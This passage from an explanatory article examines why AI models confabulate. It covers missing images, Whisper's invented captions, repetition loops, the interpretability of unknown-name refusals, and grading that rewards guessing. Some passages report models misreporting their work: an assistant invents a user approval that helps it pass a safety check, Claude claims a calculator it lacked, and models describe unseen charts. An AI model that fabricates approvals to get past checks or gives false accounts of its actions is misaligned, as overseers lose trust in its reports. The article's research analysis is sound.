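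They then changed these entries in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and asked 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" entry made the model decline almost every time, and also decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" entry reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals became much rarer.

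That last result is the best evidence that the model normally uses the signal. Because the strengthened entries were about twice as large as all the other values at that point combined, strengthening them shows that the signal can control refusal but not that it usually does. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a similar finding by Anthropic's researchers in Claude. Claude declined by default to answer questions about unfamiliar names, but "known entity" circuits could override that default, sometimes wrongly. When asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, Claude declined to answer, but it began to invent an answer when the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

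These results on unknown names don't show that models detect missing images, which are a different kind of gap. Researchers could test this with the same experiment by finding the internal values that differ when an image is attached, removing that difference, and checking whether the model stops reporting missing images.

### What training to decline reveals

For black images, indirect evidence suggests that the information is present but unused. Ahmed and colleagues developed a training method called TIDE that teaches models to decline. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times: with its own image, with a black one, with a wrong image of the same kind, and with an unrelated image. The target is an answer only in the first case, and in the other three the model has to report the problem.

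The method was applied to ten models, some several times with different random seeds. On new questions, the mirage rate for black and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages for black images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the same kind. General refusal training did not have this effect, so the examples with black and wrong images were essential.

The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so its output must already have distinguished black images from real ones, yet the original models answered anyway. Wrong images of the same kind are harder to detect because the model has to compare the details of the picture with the question.

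However, the trained models sometimes decline when the image is the right one. In four training runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the models declined 3.5% to 25% of valid images. A developer would have to measure this rate for each trained copy before releasing it.

### Calibrated against what?

A model can be perfectly calibrated without using its input. Suppose 300 of 1,000 chest X-rays in a test show pneumonia. A model that ignores the X-rays and always predicts a 30% chance of pneumonia is calibrated, because 30% of them show it. Another model might predict a 90% chance for 300 of the X-rays, 270 of which show pneumonia, and about a 4% chance for the other 700, 30 of which do. This model is also calibrated, but it is far more useful to a doctor.

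If nobody attaches an X-ray, the model that ignores images still gives 30%. That figure describes the patients in the test and contains no information about the user's own scan. A calibration test can't reveal this failure if every question comes with its image. For Whisper, the mismatch is between the training captions and the actual audio, as in the example of the thousand silent clips.

Matching the training text can even make errors unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should invent some facts even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They treat a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, and they prove that

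error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration. Half the statements in the classifier's test are valid and half are false. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has no basis for telling the right date from the others, the classifier is wrong about half the time and the model nearly always errs.

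Models make fewer errors on facts that appear often in the training text. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, for example. But if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Under the formula, a model can avoid errors if δ is large, for instance by declining to answer much more often than people do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The proof therefore applies to models that have only been trained to predict text. Later training can change the result, but it can also damage calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

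### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive later training largely to the way developers test models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. On those nine, "I don't know" earns no points, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

They propose giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating this rule in the question. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

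p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake. For a model that is 30% sure, the expected score from answering is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, which has no penalty, the expected score is 0.3 points, so it should guess.

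| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Expected points for answering. Abstaining always earns zero.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects the appeal of a simple remedy. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They used the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA:

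| Model | Right answers, without and with the remedy | Wrong answers, without and with the remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.)

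For GPT-5, the remedy reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by seven. Most users would probably welcome that, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the improved system lower. When the scoring deducts a point for a wrong answer and this rule is included in the question, the remedy raises every model's score.

### Where the argument is weak

The scoring rule assumes that a model can judge its own chance of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty does help, but the models remained overconfident. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty.

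Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers and don't distinguish a wrong date in a quiz from a wrong dose of medicine.

The researchers also didn't train any model under the new rule, so their experiment shows how grading changes scores but not that public benchmarks caused the guessing. OpenAI sharply reduced how often GPT-5 made up answers about missing charts by rewarding it for reporting that it couldn't do a task. That supports the idea that rewards matter, but it also suggests that a developer can change them without waiting for leaderboards to change.

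A model can learn to answer without evidence even when its training doesn't reward guessing. Ordinary training on questions paired with the right images more than doubled the mirage rate of the model that Ahmed and colleagues tested, although no grader gave it points for lucky guesses.

The argument applies even less to Whisper. Whisper learned to predict captions, and its training didn't award a point for each correct transcript. An empty transcript is the complete and correct answer to a silent recording, so returning one isn't abstaining. Speech detectors learn to recognise whether someone is speaking, so that isn't an arbitrary fact like a birthday.

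Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, also does not reward inventing text when the audio is silent, because every invented word counts as an error and an empty transcript has none. It does reward guessing when someone speaks unclearly, because a missing word and a wrong word each count as one error, while a correct guess counts as none. It therefore partly resembles right-or-wrong grading, but only when there is speech to transcribe.

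### Confabulation in patients and in models

In medicine, confabulation usually means a false memory that a person reports in good faith, typically after brain damage. The classic example is Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often in people who drink heavily. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may say that he was at work yesterday. Doctors call the confabulation provoked if it answers a question and spontaneous if nobody asked.

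The descriptions of missing images come closest to confabulation. They answer a question, fill a gap, and are plausible enough to pass for real reports. They resemble Anton's syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind and describe things they can't see. But these patients have lost the ability to see, while the model works normally once someone attaches the image. A change in the instructions can also make a model much more or less likely to report that the image is missing.

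An assistant that quotes an approval its user never wrote resembles a patient with a false memory, since both report an event that didn't happen. The text Whisper adds when transcribing real speech fits the concept of confabulation fairly well when it continues the speaker's topic, as when Whisper added a recipe after a remark about peanut butter.

Whisper's subtitle credits fit it poorly. They have nothing to do with the recording, and the model learned them as the correct output.

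Repetition loops resemble a different clinical symptom, perseveration, which means repeating a word or action after the reason for it has gone. When a language model lists works by an artist who doesn't exist, the result looks like confabulation, and if it then keeps repeating one title, that looks like perseveration. Document-reading models can also do both, replacing an illegible word with a plausible one or repeating a row of dots until they reach the token limit.

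*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in a technical sense, to mean answers that are arbitrary or change between attempts. This definition groups the cases differently from these comparisons. The recipe instructions that Whisper changed between April and May would count as confabulation, but a "thank you" that it produces for every silent clip would not.

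### Deception, error or indifference to truth

In its tests, OpenAI classifies a description of a missing chart as deceptive because the model misrepresents what it did by claiming to have read the chart. Applying this definition only requires comparing the reply with the facts, not knowing the model's motives. Ahmed and colleagues describe honesty in its narrowest sense as reporting only what was observed, which also doesn't depend on motives.

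In everyday use, deception usually means that the speaker knows the truth and tries to make someone believe something else. To show that a model is deceptive about a missing image, researchers would need evidence that it detects that the image is missing, that it describes the image anyway, and that the description depends on what the user is likely to believe. They could test whether the model invents less when the prompt says that the user can check the attachment. The nearest existing evidence is that reasoning models sometimes express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite answer, but that could also happen because training rewarded definite answers.

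Another view is that the model is mistaken. It handles the question as if the image were there, because images almost always accompanied such questions in training. The hypothesis of spurious images fits this view. Researchers could test it by training a probe to tell an attached image from a missing one, using cases where the model behaves correctly, and then applying the probe to mirages. If the probe indicated that an image was present, the model would be mistaken in much the same way as a person who misremembers.

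A third possibility is that truth plays no part in producing the answer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Unlike liars, they aren't trying to hide the facts. If models work this way, their text should stay the same whether or not they have an internal sign that the evidence is missing. Researchers could test this by strengthening or removing that sign, as Ferrando and colleagues did with names. If the answer didn't change, the model would be indifferent to truth in this limited sense.

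Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal steps found a possible example of confabulation. When the model had to work with the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method shows only part of what happens in the network.

The evidence favours error or indifference for most of the cases. Whisper's captions and a language model's loops can be explained without reference to what the listener believes. With black images, the models ignore available information, which looks more like indifference than error. The invented approval is harder to classify because it helped the model pass a safety check. It would be deception in the everyday sense if the model also represented that the user had never approved, but the transcript alone can't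 show whether it did.

### Taking the input away

A more practical test doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. It removes the input and checks whether the output changes. Ahmed and colleagues give a measure of this, which they call the evidence advantage:

A = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, no image)

Suppose a model gives a number plate a probability of 90% with the photo and 0.01% without it. The advantage is about 9.1, because the model could hardly have guessed the number. If "melanoma" has a probability of 60% with the photo and 55% without it, the advantage is only 0.09, and the photo has contributed almost nothing to that answer.

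Machine-translation researchers developed related tests earlier, because translation programs sometimes write fluent sentences unrelated to the original. They changed a word or two in the source sentence, which should change the translation only slightly, and checked whether it turned into something unrelated. They also measured how much each translated word depended on the source and how much on the words already written. Removing the input altogether should change the output a lot. In speech recognition, Meng and colleagues removed the input by switching off the audio part of a network to estimate the network's prior.

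An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the input. A model asked the color of a banana should say "yellow" if the photo shows a yellow one, and it will probably say "yellow" without the photo too. Similarly, if Whisper outputs "thank you" for silence, a program that deletes every transcript matching that output would also delete a "thank you" that somebody said. It helps to compare the phrase's probability given the recording with its probability given silence, because real speech should make the phrase more likely.

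A changed answer is no guarantee either, because a wrong image or the noise in an empty recording can also change it. The test therefore works best when the answer is hard to guess and a person or program has already confirmed that the input is the right one. It also takes about twice as much computing, so it suits a medical report better than a casual question about a holiday photo.

### The cases compared

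| Case | Source of the invented content | Internal signal | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings without speech | Captions that accompanied silence or music in training, completed by next-word prediction | The no-speech probability, and encoder values that partly predict which noises produce text | A good speech detector before transcription |
| Pauses in real speech | Probably the speaker's earlier words, along with stock phrases | Not measured in the interview study | A speech detector for long pauses, and a human check of doubtful passages |
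| Loops in language models | The model's own earlier text | A rising probability for each further copy, and more active repetition neurons | Sampling at a higher temperature, or a penalty on repeated continuations, though neither supplies missing knowledge |
| Loops in reasoning models and document readers | Steps the model can't complete, or repetitive and unclear pages | In reasoning models, ideas that recur before the wording does | Training that prefers outputs without loops, and stopping or rejecting loops that remain |
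| Questions about missing images | The usual answers to such questions, and clues in their wording | Probes partly identify answers that would stay the same without the image | Checking for the attachment, and training on black and wrong images |
| Missing tools, files or facts | What normally follows such a request in the training text | Doubts in the written reasoning that don't reach the answer | Rewards for admitting the gap, tested on complete requests as well |
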